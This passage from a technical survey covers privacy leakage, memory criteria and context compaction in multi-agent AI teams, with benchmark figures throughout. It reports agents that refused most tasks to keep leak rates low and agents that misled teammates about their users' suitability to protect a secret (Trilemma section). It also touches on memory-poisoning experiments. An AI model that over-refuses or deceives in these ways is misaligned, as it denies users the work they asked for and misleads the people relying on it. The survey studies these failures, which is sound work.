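Leakage happens when a fact reaches a recipient that the rule excludes, such as when the order agent writes "we can't go above $150" to the supplier. Over-withholding happens when an agent keeps back a fact that the rule allows it to share and the recipient needs. An orchestrator that hides the $150 ceiling from the reviewer is over-withholding.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other because the agent sometimes misjudges which facts a rule covers. A cautious orchestrator might treat everything about money as confidential, which protects the ceiling but prevents the reviewer from doing its job. A more open orchestrator might send the whole budget to every agent, so the order agent has the ceiling in its context when it writes to the supplier. An agent that judges better can reduce both errors at once.

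A low leak rate therefore means little without a measure of what the agent got done. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate ordinary software. GPT-5.4 refused to act in 41.9% of scenarios, which kept its leak rate down. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 1.7%.

Sometimes an agent can pass on a fact in a coarser form. *PrivScope* (2026) counts sending an exact address as over-disclosure when a neighbourhood would do. Similarly, when the order agent asks whether $140 is acceptable, the orchestrator could answer "yes" without revealing the exact ceiling. But repeated answers can reveal it, since ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find any whole-dollar ceiling from $1 to $1,024.

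An agent's actions can also reveal a fact it must not share. *SPILLage* (2026) describes this risk for agents that use the web. If the order agent rejects every offer above $150 and accepts the first one below it, the supplier can guess the price ceiling.

### SOTOPIA-TOM: checking the policy and modelling the others

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents each. In one scenario, a human-resources agent helps a manager and a finance agent plan layoffs but must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave.

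Every fact has a sensitivity label. An agent may post a "public" fact to the whole group, but should send a "private" one only by direct message. Each agent also has a sharing policy that lists which facts the agent may share and which it must not. The model decides what to write and to whom, and the program delivers each direct message only to the recipients it names.

The researchers compared four prompts:

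- The baseline tells the agent to pursue its objective and use direct messages for sensitive content.
- The policy check makes the agent review its progress before each message, choose what to offer and request, pick a channel, and check the planned message against its must-not-share list.
- ToM-Coach adds "theory of mind", which means working out what others know and want. A separate model call on every turn rereads the conversation and writes a short note about the other agents' aims and any attempts to extract secrets.
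- ToM-Belief keeps a running record of what each other agent knows, lacks and wants, and updates it with each turn's new messages.

A model then scored the conversations. The sharing score gives credit for each permitted fact that the agent shared through the right channel and each forbidden fact that it kept back. The asking score is the share of needed facts that the agent requested from the right colleague through the right channel, and speed measures how early it got them. The violation rate is the number of serious leaks divided by the number of private facts, up to a maximum of 1. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a very low score on one measure pulls down the whole:

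$$\text{overall} = \big[\text{sharing}\cdot\text{asking}\cdot\text{speed}\cdot(1-\text{violations})\big]^{1/4}$$

Averaged over the six models in the study, the results in per cent are:

| Prompt | Sharing | Asking | Speed | Violations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.9 | 17.6 | 51.5 | 9.5 | 31.5 |
| Policy check | 59.3 | 22.0 | 54.6 | 7.4 | 37.4 |
| ToM-Coach | 63.3 | 21.2 | 59.8 | 4.3 | 41.5 |
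| ToM-Belief | 63.8 | 25.2 | 63.2 | 4.4 | 45.1 |

The averages combine models with very different results. ToM-Coach cut Llama-4-Maverick's violation rate from 24.3% to 6.7%. The policy check raised DeepSeek-R1's rate from 1.5% to 5.1%, but for GPT-5 it prevented more violations than either theory-of-mind prompt. GPT-5 with ToM-Coach had the best overall score, 62%.

YS and colleagues conclude that sharing and privacy don't conflict, since the prompts that improved one usually improved the other. The scoring explains part of this, because the sharing score also rewards agents for withholding forbidden facts. Better evidence is that the share of conversations in which no agent obtained anything it needed fell from 15.5% with the baseline to 4.7% with ToM-Belief, so the agents did exchange more while leaking less.

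Some of the gain seems to come from thinking about the other agents. In a test with GPT-4o, the researchers replaced the record of other agents with an equally long record of the agent's own plans. The violation rate was 7.1% with this version and 2.7% with ToM-Belief.

Asking was the weakest skill for every model. In 79.8% of the failures, the agent never asked for the fact. The scenarios are easier than ordinary work in one respect, because each agent gets an explicit list of its secrets, and users seldom write such a list.

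### 1-2-3 Check: removing private facts or labelling them

*1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one agent to decide what is private and another to write. In the main task, three people discuss ordinary business and a secret about a colleague, who joins later. The system has to summarise the meeting for everyone, including the ordinary business but not the secret.

An extractor lists the events of the meeting, a checker classifies each as public or private, and an executor writes the summary. In a two-agent version, the extractor also classifies the events. The researchers compared passing the executor only the public events with passing it all the events, with the private ones labelled. They also ran each version with and without giving the executor the original transcript.

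| Arrangement | Llama, leaks (%) | Llama, omissions (%) | GPT-4o, leaks (%) | GPT-4o, omissions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.5 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 12.0 |
| One agent, reasoning in steps | 3.0 | 27.5 | 2.0 | 32.5 |
| Three agents, labelled | 24.0 | 23.5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Three agents, public only | 3.0 | 19.5 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Three agents, labelled, no transcript | 13.0 | 23.5 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
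| Three agents, public only, no transcript | 9.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Two agents, public only, no transcript | 0.5 | 47.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |

Llama-3.1-70B did better with only the public events, while GPT-4o leaked less with labels. When GPT-4o leaked less, it usually omitted more. Its step-by-step version leaked least and omitted most.

"Public only" is a misleading name when the executor also has the transcript, because the secret is still in its context. Only the versions without a transcript can keep the secret from the executor, and only if the earlier agent classifies it correctly. The executor can't tell when the earlier agent has mislabeled a secret as public, and it can't restore public information that the earlier agent left out. The inability to restore information is probably why two Llama agents omitted public information from 47% of summaries.

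The margins of error reach up to 9 points, so the exact ranking isn't reliable. On a second benchmark, where agents wrote emails and other messages, the share of actions that kept the secret rose by 15 to 19 points with the three-agent arrangement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The arrangement needs several model calls for each output, and someone has to define what counts as private in each field.

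### Leaks through reasoning traces and internal messages

An agent that keeps a secret out of its answer may still write it in its reasoning trace, which matters if other people or programs can read the trace. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) told eight open-weight reasoning models to replace personal details in their traces with placeholders such as "<name>". Seven of the models used placeholders in fewer than 2% of traces. Depending on the model, 19 to 78% of traces contained real personal data. On average, the models continued reasoning in the answer itself in 5.55% of outputs.

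More reasoning made the answers more cautious. When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy score of their answers rose by 9.85 points on average. But two of the models also shared less of the information they should have shared, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, and the traces contained more private data. Replacing the personal details in the traces before the models answered raised privacy by 3.13 points but lowered usefulness by 8.13 points, evidently because the models needed some of those details to decide what to say. These models are now old, but *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) lists several later studies of the same problem.

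Agents leak more sensitive information in messages to each other than in their final answers. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave pairs of agents tasks such as scheduling a patient's appointment. The agents had access to a file that typically held 29 sensitive details, of which the task needed three. Unneeded details appeared in 27.2% of final outputs and 68.8% of exchanges between the agents. In 41.7% of runs, they appeared only in the exchanges. The rates were similar with and without an attacker.

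This definition of leakage is strict, because a detail counts as leaked even if it goes only to a trusted agent on the same team. But internal messages end up in logs and shared memory, where more people and programs can read them. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are dated.

In a larger team, a protected fact can reach more agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 of the same scenarios with up to ten agents and gave the added agents no permission to receive the protected facts. About 61 to 63% of runs had a leak somewhere, whatever the layout. A protected fact reached one of the added agents in 34 to 39% of runs when seven agents worked under a single coordinator, and in 50 to 52% when they worked in a two-level hierarchy.

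The hierarchy's figure also depended on the software connecting the agents. The first framework kept a shared state that later agents could read. In a different framework, where an agent had to repeat a fact to pass it on, facts that needed relaying seldom arrived, and the hierarchy's figure was only 24.7%.

### What instructions achieve

The easiest way to enforce a rule is to write it in the prompt, and firmer wording helps. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested agents that fill in forms for outside tools. The leak rate was 60.0% with a mild rule and fell to 46.7% and then 26.7% with more explicit ones, with 30 sessions behind each figure.

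Instructions also seem to work better on some channels than others. In scenarios without attackers, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that a privacy prompt cut leaks in the final output from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal traffic only from 31% to 29%.

A strong instruction can make current models keep a particular secret, but it may also make them mislead others. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company where personal agents assign staff to two projects. Alice and Carol have each told a friend in confidence that they won't work with Bob because of past harassment. One of them has to work with him, and the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons.

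Across seven open-weight models, 71% of Alice's and Carol's agents revealed the preference when their prompt didn't mention confidentiality. That share fell to 29% with a general instruction and 1% with a strong, specific one. But the share of agents that misled nobody also fell, from 38% to 20% with the general instruction and 21% with the strong one. Some agents claimed that their user was well suited to the other project, although they had read that she was unprepared for it. Adding an instruction never to lie didn't reduce such claims.

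With the general instruction, only 16 of 70 runs ended with both projects staffed. Secrecy doesn't explain all of the failures, because both agents wanted the same project and one had to give way. The result also comes from a single scenario, designed so that every option had a drawback.

In the leaks that remained, agents tended to check before posting whether a message contained Bob's name or mentioned an incident, but they didn't check what a reader could infer from it. A typical message called the pairing on Bob's project "a hard constraint", and most such messages went to a channel that Bob could read.

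### What it takes to enforce a rule in code

Alternatively, the program can withhold the fact from the agent that must not share it. In the purchasing team, it could give the $150 ceiling to the orchestrator and the reviewer but leave it out of every text the order agent receives. The supplier then couldn't get the ceiling from the order agent by asking questions, and the protection wouldn't depend on an instruction that a summary might drop.

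This makes the order agent less useful, because it can't tell a good offer from an impossible one and has to refer each offer to the orchestrator, which adds calls and delay. Withholding access suits facts that an agent doesn't need for its own work. An agent that must reason with a fact has to receive it, and then only an instruction or a check on its outgoing messages can stop it from passing the fact on.

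El Yagoubi and colleagues tested such a check, a program that removed details outside the permitted set from internal messages and memory. It cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, a much larger reduction than the privacy prompt produced. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in cases where agents had a legitimate reason to share.

A filter that takes account of the recipient should block fewer permitted disclosures. Ogundoyin and Ikram built one that looks for protected facts, checks whether the recipient may have each one, and disguises or removes those the recipient may not have. It preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% for a filter that removes every protected fact it detects. It still let through 29.25% of forbidden disclosures, about the same as the other filter (28.3%).

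That comparison rests on only 303 permitted disclosures from 10 scenarios. The paper also reports that none of them got through when no filter was running, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of the measure, so the result needs some caution. The figures for leaks have a firmer basis. Of the leaks that remained with the filter running, 95.5% were facts it had failed to detect. The filter did worst on facts without a fixed format, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, and let through 55.7% of those.

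A rule enforced in code can also fail if the code checks the wrong thing. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a team of agents that audited a company's support tickets for exposed personal data. The agents sent three notices to an outside compliance office, and two of these contained the confidential findings. A rule that only checks which tools an agent calls would treat all three notices the same. The third notice contained only the reference number of a draft that held the same findings, so even a filter that read the notice's text would have found nothing to remove.

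## Memory criteria: what agents write down, keep and delete

A sharing rule applies when an agent sends a message. If the agent also writes a fact from that message to lasting memory, other agents may read it days later, when it could be out of date. A team therefore also needs a memory criterion, the rule for what agents write to lasting memory and what happens to each entry afterwards.

### Four decisions about an entry

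Suppose the order agent stores the supplier's offer to replace wrong deliveries for free within 14 days. Admission is the decision to store this offer. If the supplier shortens the period to 7 days, correction determines whether the new figure replaces the old one or is stored alongside it. Deletion determines when the entry is removed from memory, for example when the company changes supplier. Access determines which agents may read the entry and which may write or change it.

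After compaction, an agent continues from a summary that is part of its context, so the model receives it in every call. Lasting memory is stored outside the context, in a file or database, and has no effect until something copies an entry into a call. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reproduces the prompt "Store durable memories now", which one agent program uses just before compaction to have the agent write memory entries separately from the summary.

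Research has concentrated on writing and retrieving memory entries. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) sorted 435 works on agents with lasting state by the operations they covered. Retrieval appeared in 269 and writing in 200, but forgetting in only 66. Just 27 included any rollback (undoing decisions that relied on a bad entry), and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. The collection doesn't cover the whole field, but most of the search rounds were specifically for work on topics like deletion and rollback, so the search method probably doesn't explain the imbalance.

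### Slack's security investigations

Slack, the workplace-messaging company, uses a team of agents to investigate security alerts. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* (2026) describes how the agents share what they learn. A Director plans the investigation and questions Experts, each with tools for one subject, such as cloud services or user accounts. A Critic, running on a stronger model, checks the Experts' findings. The investigation runs in rounds until the Director ends it, and may take hundreds of model calls.

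The program passes no message history from one agent run to the next. Three documents carry the investigation forward instead:

| Document | Writer | Main readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Director | every agent | the Director's working notes |
| Review | Critic | the Critic, when it builds the Timeline | the Experts' findings, each with a credibility score |
| Timeline | Critic | the Director, and the Critic in the next round | the most plausible order of events, with gaps |

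Each Journal entry has one of six types: decision, observation, finding, question, action or hypothesis. The Director can add a priority, follow-up actions and references to evidence, and the program adds the phase, round and time. The tool can only add entries, so the Journal's contents depend on what the Director chooses to record. An abandoned hypothesis stays in every agent's prompt, though the Director may correct it in a later entry.

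For the Review, the Critic receives a summary of all the Experts' findings. Four tools let it look up the details of any tool call an Expert cited, what the call returned, and which tools each Expert had. It can therefore check a finding against the data, and also notice that the Director asked an Expert without the right tools. It then scores each finding. Slack gives the distribution for 170,000 findings:

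| Score | Label | Criterion | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | several sources, nothing contradictory | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | corroborated by a single source | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | mixed evidence | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | poor evidence | 10.4% |
| 0.0–0.29 | Misguided | no evidence, or misinterpreted evidence | 15.4% |

In total, 25.8% of findings scored below the threshold for "plausible". A language model assigned these scores, and Slack doesn't report how many of the low-scoring findings were wrong.

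The Critic then builds the Timeline from the latest Review, the previous Timeline and the Journal, without using tools. It includes only events with credible citations, merges duplicates and uses the better-supported time when times conflict. It also lists up to three important gaps and gives the Timeline an overall score. One sample case involved an alert that someone had loaded a kernel module, which is code that extends the operating system. In a Timeline scored 0.83, the Critic concluded that a developer had only installed a package and that the detection rule had matched a script's name. One gap it listed was that nobody had identified the command that started the installation.

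Slack argues that a hallucination can survive the Timeline only if it fits the evidence better than the real observations it competes with. But the same test could also exclude a true finding that fits the story badly.

### Why a stale entry can be worse than none

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) calls a memory stale when its content has been withdrawn from the current record on the same question. A stale memory may still link correctly to its original source, so a citation doesn't prove that a memory is current.

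In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm such entries can do. A simulated agent chose tools for 160 tasks in each of 50 runs. In one phase, the tool that had worked before was no longer the right choice. In that phase, the agent succeeded in 21.0% of tasks with an append-only memory (which keeps every entry available), 30.9% with no memory, and 95.0% with a memory that retired contradicted entries. A version that ran real tools on real files gave almost the same figures. Fixed scripts made the choices in both versions, so the results show the effect of each memory rule, not how readily a language model trusts an old entry.

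Without a memory, the agent falls back on a weak guess that is sometimes right. A stale entry steers it to the old choice, which is now always wrong. Searching by relevance doesn't help, because the entry matches the question as well as it did when it was true. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the program retrieves the stale entry, $\eta$ the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ the benefit of the memory's entries that are still current. Memory is worse than none when

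$$\xi\eta > b$$

For example, if the program retrieves the stale entry in 60% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, the entry lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points. If the current entries raise it by only 20 points, the agent would do better with no memory.

To retire entries, TEPA gives each one a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value. New evidence with the same key either supports the value or contradicts it. With $s$ supporting and $f$ contradicting observations, the estimated chance that the entry is still valid is

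$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The program retires the entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if its recent success rate falls below 0.34. The second condition matters for well-established entries, because after ten confirmations it would take 25 contradictions to push $q$ below 0.3. Retired entries go to an archive that people can inspect but the agent doesn't search. Most of the remaining errors came in the first few tasks after a change, before enough contradictions had accumulated.

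In the tool tests, replacing the old value with the newest one did no better than append-only memory. The program saved only successful choices, and the stale entry kept causing failures, so it often had nothing new to save. When new facts arrived directly and a language model answered questions about them, simple replacement and TEPA both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory.

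Retiring entries may only undo the harm that memory caused. In a test with changing user preferences, Zhou and colleagues found no significant overall difference between a version of TEPA and no memory. TEPA also needs clear keys. It scored 4.0% on questions that required linking several facts, compared with 8.0% for append-only memory. On a much longer version of the single-fact test, it scored zero, compared with 35.0% for append-only memory.

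Marking entries as outdated works only if every copy is marked. *StaleBench* (2026) found that one release of a deployed memory system presented both the current and an outdated value 94.7% of the time. In *Knowing the Store* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini sometimes gave an outdated value even with the correction in view. In one comparison, it did so 16 times when another line still presented the old value as active, and never when every line containing that value was marked.

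An agent can create such a copy itself. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested a filter that hid a revoked policy from agents. Without the filter, 44.2% of 810 decisions were unsafe, and with it none were. But if the agent had already saved a decision based on the policy, the filter did not cover that new entry. In the more realistic of two tests, the saved decision remained active in 22 runs, and the next decision was unsafe in 19 of them despite the filter. To delete a fact fully, a program needs a record of which later entries depend on it.

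### What to keep for a group decision

True entries can mislead, as stale ones do, if a memory keeps an unbalanced selection of them. Imel and colleagues gave a final decision-maker notes that kept some of the facts from each task. Each task had five facts supporting the right option, three supporting a tempting rival and four irrelevant to the choice. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 13.5% when the kept facts put the right option two points behind and 96.2% when they put it at least four points ahead.

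Keeping the rarest facts worked well when useful facts were private and misleading ones were shared. When this was reversed, accuracy fell to between 18 and 40%, depending on the model. Keeping the facts mentioned first gave 92 to 96% accuracy in that case. A rule based on rarity is therefore risky, because a program usually can't detect which arrangement applies.

Removing agents' names from the facts also had mixed results. It helped when the misleading facts were the shared ones, but lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points in the reverse arrangement.

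None of these rules can keep a fact that no agent mentioned. In free discussions, agents running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stated only about 1.7% of their private facts in full. The same model chose correctly 25.6% of the time from the transcript, compared with 89.7% when it received every fact. Prompting agents to give their evidence before a recommendation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from the transcript by 25 to 31 points but made no detectable difference for Qwen. When the discussion contained more evidence, the rule for keeping it mattered again. Llama scored 57.1% from notes that kept the rarest facts and 22.9% from notes that kept the first ones mentioned.

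### When many agents read one wrong entry

An error in one agent's private memory can reach other agents only through its messages and actions. Shared memory exposes every agent that reads it to the error, including those that never had the original evidence. Errors also persist in memory. When *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted distorted entries into a single agent's memory, 80% were still there at the end of the conversation, and 97% of the wrong answers cited them.

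Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested how the contents of a shared memory affect a reader's answer. Six agents read various sources and proposed claims for the memory over six rounds, and a separate reader then answered a question from the memory alone. They ran the test with three small open-weight models and Claude Opus 5.

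When the memory was empty, the reader declined to answer in all 1,551 tests. When it held one false claim and nothing to contradict it, the reader confidently repeated the claim in 97 to 99% of tests, depending on the model. Readers that can check other sources might do better.

The reader was much less likely to give only the false value when there was also a true entry. It did so in 15% of 160 tests and named both values in another 46. This protection weakened as false entries accumulated. When there were at least three false entries and one true entry, 42% of answers gave only the false value. All of these tests came from one type of scenario, in which a later source confirmed the truth.

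Copies also make a claim look better supported than it is. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, describe a "false majority", in which several entries with the same origin outvote independent evidence. The resulting conclusion may then go back into memory as one more entry. Their method estimates how many independent sources the retrieved entries really represent:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \Big(\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

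Here $p_j$ is source $j$'s share of the total, and $\alpha$ controls how much weight the dominant sources get. Extra copies don't increase a source's share. If four entries clearly come from one source and a fifth from another, each source has a share of one half, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 2, not 5.

Whether agents create more errors by rereading their own memory is less clear. When Li and colleagues stopped Claude Opus 5 agents from reading the shared memory, they proposed 2.2 claims per run, down from 8.3. But the number of false entries over 60 runs barely changed, from 28 to 27, because the agents had mostly been agreeing with errors that came from the original sources. Every claim entered the memory in this test, so the test doesn't show whether the extra agreement would help false claims pass a vote.

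### A correct finding that nobody has confirmed

A single agent's correct but surprising finding is a hard case for any memory criterion. Suppose the purchasing team's shared memory has three entries that describe the delivered connectors as six-pin: the delivery agent's report, the orchestrator's conclusion and the reviewer's approval. All three are based on the smudged label. The delivery agent then receives a photograph of the open bag and correctly counts eight pins. This contradicts all three entries, and no other agent has examined the photograph.

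A recency rule would keep the new count, but it would also keep any later mistake, so the next time the orchestrator repeated "six-pin", the error would replace the correct count. A relevance rule would keep the count along with all three wrong entries, because they are just as relevant to the question.

Agreement among agents is the least suitable criterion for deciding what to store. One group of rules that Li and colleagues tested required two independent sources before a claim could enter the shared memory. Depending on the model, these rules admitted 5 to 13% of the true claims and 12 to 31% of the false ones. They detected exact copies well but often counted reworded copies as independent support.

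Checking for copies is still useful if a lone observation isn't automatically rejected. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) compared such policies on 120 candidate entries from their own project's records. Their main method considers where claims came from and looks for counterevidence. Only 3.2% of the entries it accepted were unsafe to store, but it accepted 44.8% of the good ones and sent 69.2% of all candidates to human review. A simpler policy sent claims to review only if they might depend on one another, and judged independent ones by source and scope. It had almost the same error rate (3.3%), accepted 88.1% of the good entries and sent 49.2% of all candidates to review. This policy could accept the pin count based on its photograph.

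That result may not carry over to other teams' records. Reviewers examined 133 high-impact candidates from outside coding agents and judged none safe to store automatically. Many were routine program output or notes that made sense only within one task.

Source credibility is a better criterion for the pin count, since a photograph of the connectors is stronger evidence than a smudged label. Of the rules Li and colleagues tested, one that admitted claims only from authoritative sources best kept errors out while still letting the reader answer. Under this rule, the reader gave a false answer in 6 to 9% of tests, compared with 22 to 47% under the other rules that let it answer. But the rule also withholds a claim when a contradiction is unresolved, so the three old entries could keep the new one out. It can also admit a false claim because of how the source is labelled. When the researchers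 labelled a reworded copy as an official document, the reader adopted the false claim 70% of the time.

In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5 were unreliable judges of which claims to admit to memory. Llama accepted 32.3% of true claims and 32.5% of false ones, while Claude accepted 43.5% of true claims and 47.3% of false ones. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) argues that the same confidence score can mean different things for different kinds of claim, which makes a single threshold a poor default. For example, a count of visible pins and a theory about the supplier's mistake shouldn't have to meet the same cutoff.

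Slack's criteria allow a finding with a single source to score up to 0.89, so a pin count with the photograph attached could count as highly plausible. The finding could still be lost later, at the Timeline, where the Critic removes findings that conflict with the wider story. But the Critic can list the conflict as a gap, which gives the Director a reason to investigate. sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Streamlining security investigations with agents* (2025) describes an investigation in which the Critic noticed exposed credentials that an Expert had missed, and the Director changed course. This shows that the arrangement can work, but Slack chose the example for publication, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

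It seems best to store the pin count as unconfirmed, with the photograph attached, beside the entries it contradicts. The tests with competing entries suggest that this would make readers less likely to repeat the error. The memory should also record that all three six-pin entries rest on one label, so that readers don't count them as three separate confirmations.

Another agent should then count the pins. This takes little effort with a photograph, but a team can't check every entry. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* found that models with a limited number of checks often relied on outdated constraints without checking them. It is worth searching the earlier history before rejecting a finding with weaker citations. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a wider search of that history found support for nearly 60% of the memories whose own citations were insufficient.

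## How context compaction works and what it must lose

Compaction replaces an agent's history, whereas writing a memory entry leaves it intact. After compaction, the agent loses whatever the replacement omits unless it can find that information elsewhere. Researchers have mostly studied compaction in single agents. In a team, each agent would compact its own history separately, so the orchestrator could lose a fact that a subagent still has.

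### One compaction, step by step

Suppose the purchasing team's orchestrator has a context window of 200,000 tokens. The program regularly counts the tokens in the orchestrator's history and compares the total with a threshold. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) reports that programs often set this threshold at 70 to 90% of the window. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a manual page for the institute's testing software Inspect, gives a default of 90%, which would be 180,000 tokens here. The threshold has to be below the window because the model must read the whole history once more to summarise it. Developers who worry about context rot can set it much lower. Anthropic's interface accepts thresholds as low as 50,000 tokens.

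Once the history passes the threshold, the program adds a summarising prompt. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) reproduce the one they used in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Under this prompt, the summary should cover what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. It should also include the user's lasting requests and constraints, and the reasons for important technical decisions. The model then writes the summary in an ordinary call.

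The program now replaces the history with the summary. Programs differ in what else they keep. In Salle and colleagues' setup, the new context has the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue, so the user's original request survives only if the summary restates it. Inspect also keeps the original input, so it would preserve the purchasing team's $100 rule word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that keeps the last few turns unchanged and summarises only the older ones.

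Developers can't always check what compaction kept. Anthropic returns a readable summary, but OpenAI's interface returns an encrypted item that isn't meant for human readers, so a developer using that interface couldn't tell from the item whether the $100 rule was still there.

The agent continues from the new context, and its history grows again. At the next compaction, the model receives the first summary and whatever has happened since, not the original history. If the first summary left out the $100 rule and nobody has repeated it, the second summary can't restore it. Codex displays a warning that "multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

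Most programs keep the full history on disk, so an agent could reread it and write a new summary for every question. This would be too slow and expensive for most purposes. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with Claude Fable 5, reading a history of 800,000 tokens would cost $8, and writing a summary of 100,000 tokens would cost another $5 and take about 26 minutes.

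Compaction happens between an agent's calls, so the summary may be the agent's only sign of it. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) describes testing a compaction program with the threshold set to zero, so that a single message triggered it. When asked whether it had experienced compaction, the agent said no. It acknowledged that its context included a summary, but described it as a briefing the system had supplied at the start of the conversation. When Waites added a line to the context with the number of compactions so far, the agent answered correctly.

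This is a single observation, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. But the mistake is easy to explain, because a compaction summary looks much like a briefing from someone else. A compaction count takes up only a few tokens and gives the agent a reason to treat its summary with some caution.

### Selection and generation

Tirmazi and colleagues divide compaction methods into two classes. Selection keeps some items from the history, such as messages or tool results, and drops the others. Generation writes new text. Among four widely used coding agents, two rely on generation alone and two combine it with selection:

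| Program | Selection | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | none | a summary of the history |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | none | a summary in a fixed XML structure |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | reduces large tool outputs first | a summary if that isn't enough |
| OpenCode | can clear old tool outputs | a summary when the history no longer fits |

OpenCode's selection step works backwards from the latest message. It keeps the last exchange and, by default, the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool output. It replaces older outputs with a short placeholder but keeps each tool's name and the inputs the agent gave it. The step runs only if it would free at least 20,000 tokens.

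Selection keeps the exact text of whatever it retains, but it can't condense ten pages of test results into one sentence. Generation can, but the sentence may be wrong. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent followed it, and the tests failed.

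### Compaction as a message to a later call

Tirmazi and colleagues describe each class as a game between a compaction method and an adversary that stands for the agent's future needs. In the Context Selection Game, the history is a set $X$ of items, and item $x$ takes up $s(x)$ bits. The method keeps a subset $S$ that fits a budget $B$:

$$\sum_{x \in S} s(x) \le B$$

A query $q$ arrives only after the set $S$ of kept items is fixed. A score $v_q(S)$ between 0 and 1 measures how well $S$ answers the query, and the error is $1 - v_q(S)$.

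In the Context Generation Game, the method consists of a condenser and an interpreter. The condenser turns the history into any message of at most $B$ bits, and the interpreter produces an answer from the message and the query. In an agent, the condenser is the call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is a later call that reads it.

If the history and query come from a known probability distribution, the error is averaged over that distribution. Otherwise, an adversary picks both without seeing the summary, and the measure is the expected error in the worst case.

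Computer scientists have studied the same problem for decades under another name. In one-way communication, Alice has some data and Bob has a question about it. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his question, and Bob has to answer from it. The one-way communication complexity $R^{\rightarrow}_{\epsilon}$ is the smallest number of bits that lets them keep the error at or below $\epsilon$. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest adequate summary has exactly this length:

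$$B_{\min}(\epsilon) = R^{\rightarrow}_{\epsilon}$$

A strategy for the game is a pair of functions, one from history to message and the other from message and query to answer. A one-way protocol is the same kind of pair, with Alice computing the first function and Bob the second. Every strategy is therefore a protocol with the same message length and the same error on every input, and vice versa, so the two minimums are equal. If the method makes random choices, the argument applies to each outcome of those choices and therefore to their average.

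The theorem is mainly a translation that lets developers apply known limits to compaction. The manual in Chu and Shen's lookup task is a simple example of such a limit, and Tirmazi and colleagues give a more practical one. An agent scans a software project, records which outside packages it uses, and compacts. Later the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. The list might name any single package, so, as with the manual's entries, the summary must contain enough information to answer correctly for every possible package. When the project uses a small fraction of all possible packages, such a summary can't be much shorter than a plain list of the project's packages.

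### How much selection can waste

Generation never needs more space than selection, because a generated message can list the selected items. Tirmazi and colleagues also construct a case where generation needs far less.

Suppose a history contains some subset of $n$ possible items, and a query asks which ones. Each item has a label of $\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is a power of two and at least 4. A generated message can answer the query in $n$ bits, using 1 for each item that is present and 0 for each that is absent. Any selection method that never makes a mistake needs a budget of $n \log_2 n$ bits. With 1,024 possible items, selection needs 10,240 bits, compared with 1,024 for the generated message.

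Selection needs $n \log_2 n$ bits in the worst case, even if the method can drop some items and let the reader infer them from the others. Different histories need different answers, so the method must keep a different subset of items for each history. There are exactly as many possible subsets as histories, so the method must use every subset for some history, including the full set of $n$ items. It can only keep items that are present, so it can keep all $n$ only when the history contains all $n$. For that history, it uses $n \log_2 n$ bits.

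The gap is therefore a factor of $\log_2 n$ for this query. How large it can get for other queries is an open problem. A language model may also be unable to find and write the shorter encoding.

### A Bloom filter and a deployed summariser

Researchers can use the theorem to compare a real summariser with the best achievable one if the limit for the query is known. The limit is known for membership queries, which ask whether an item was in a recorded set.

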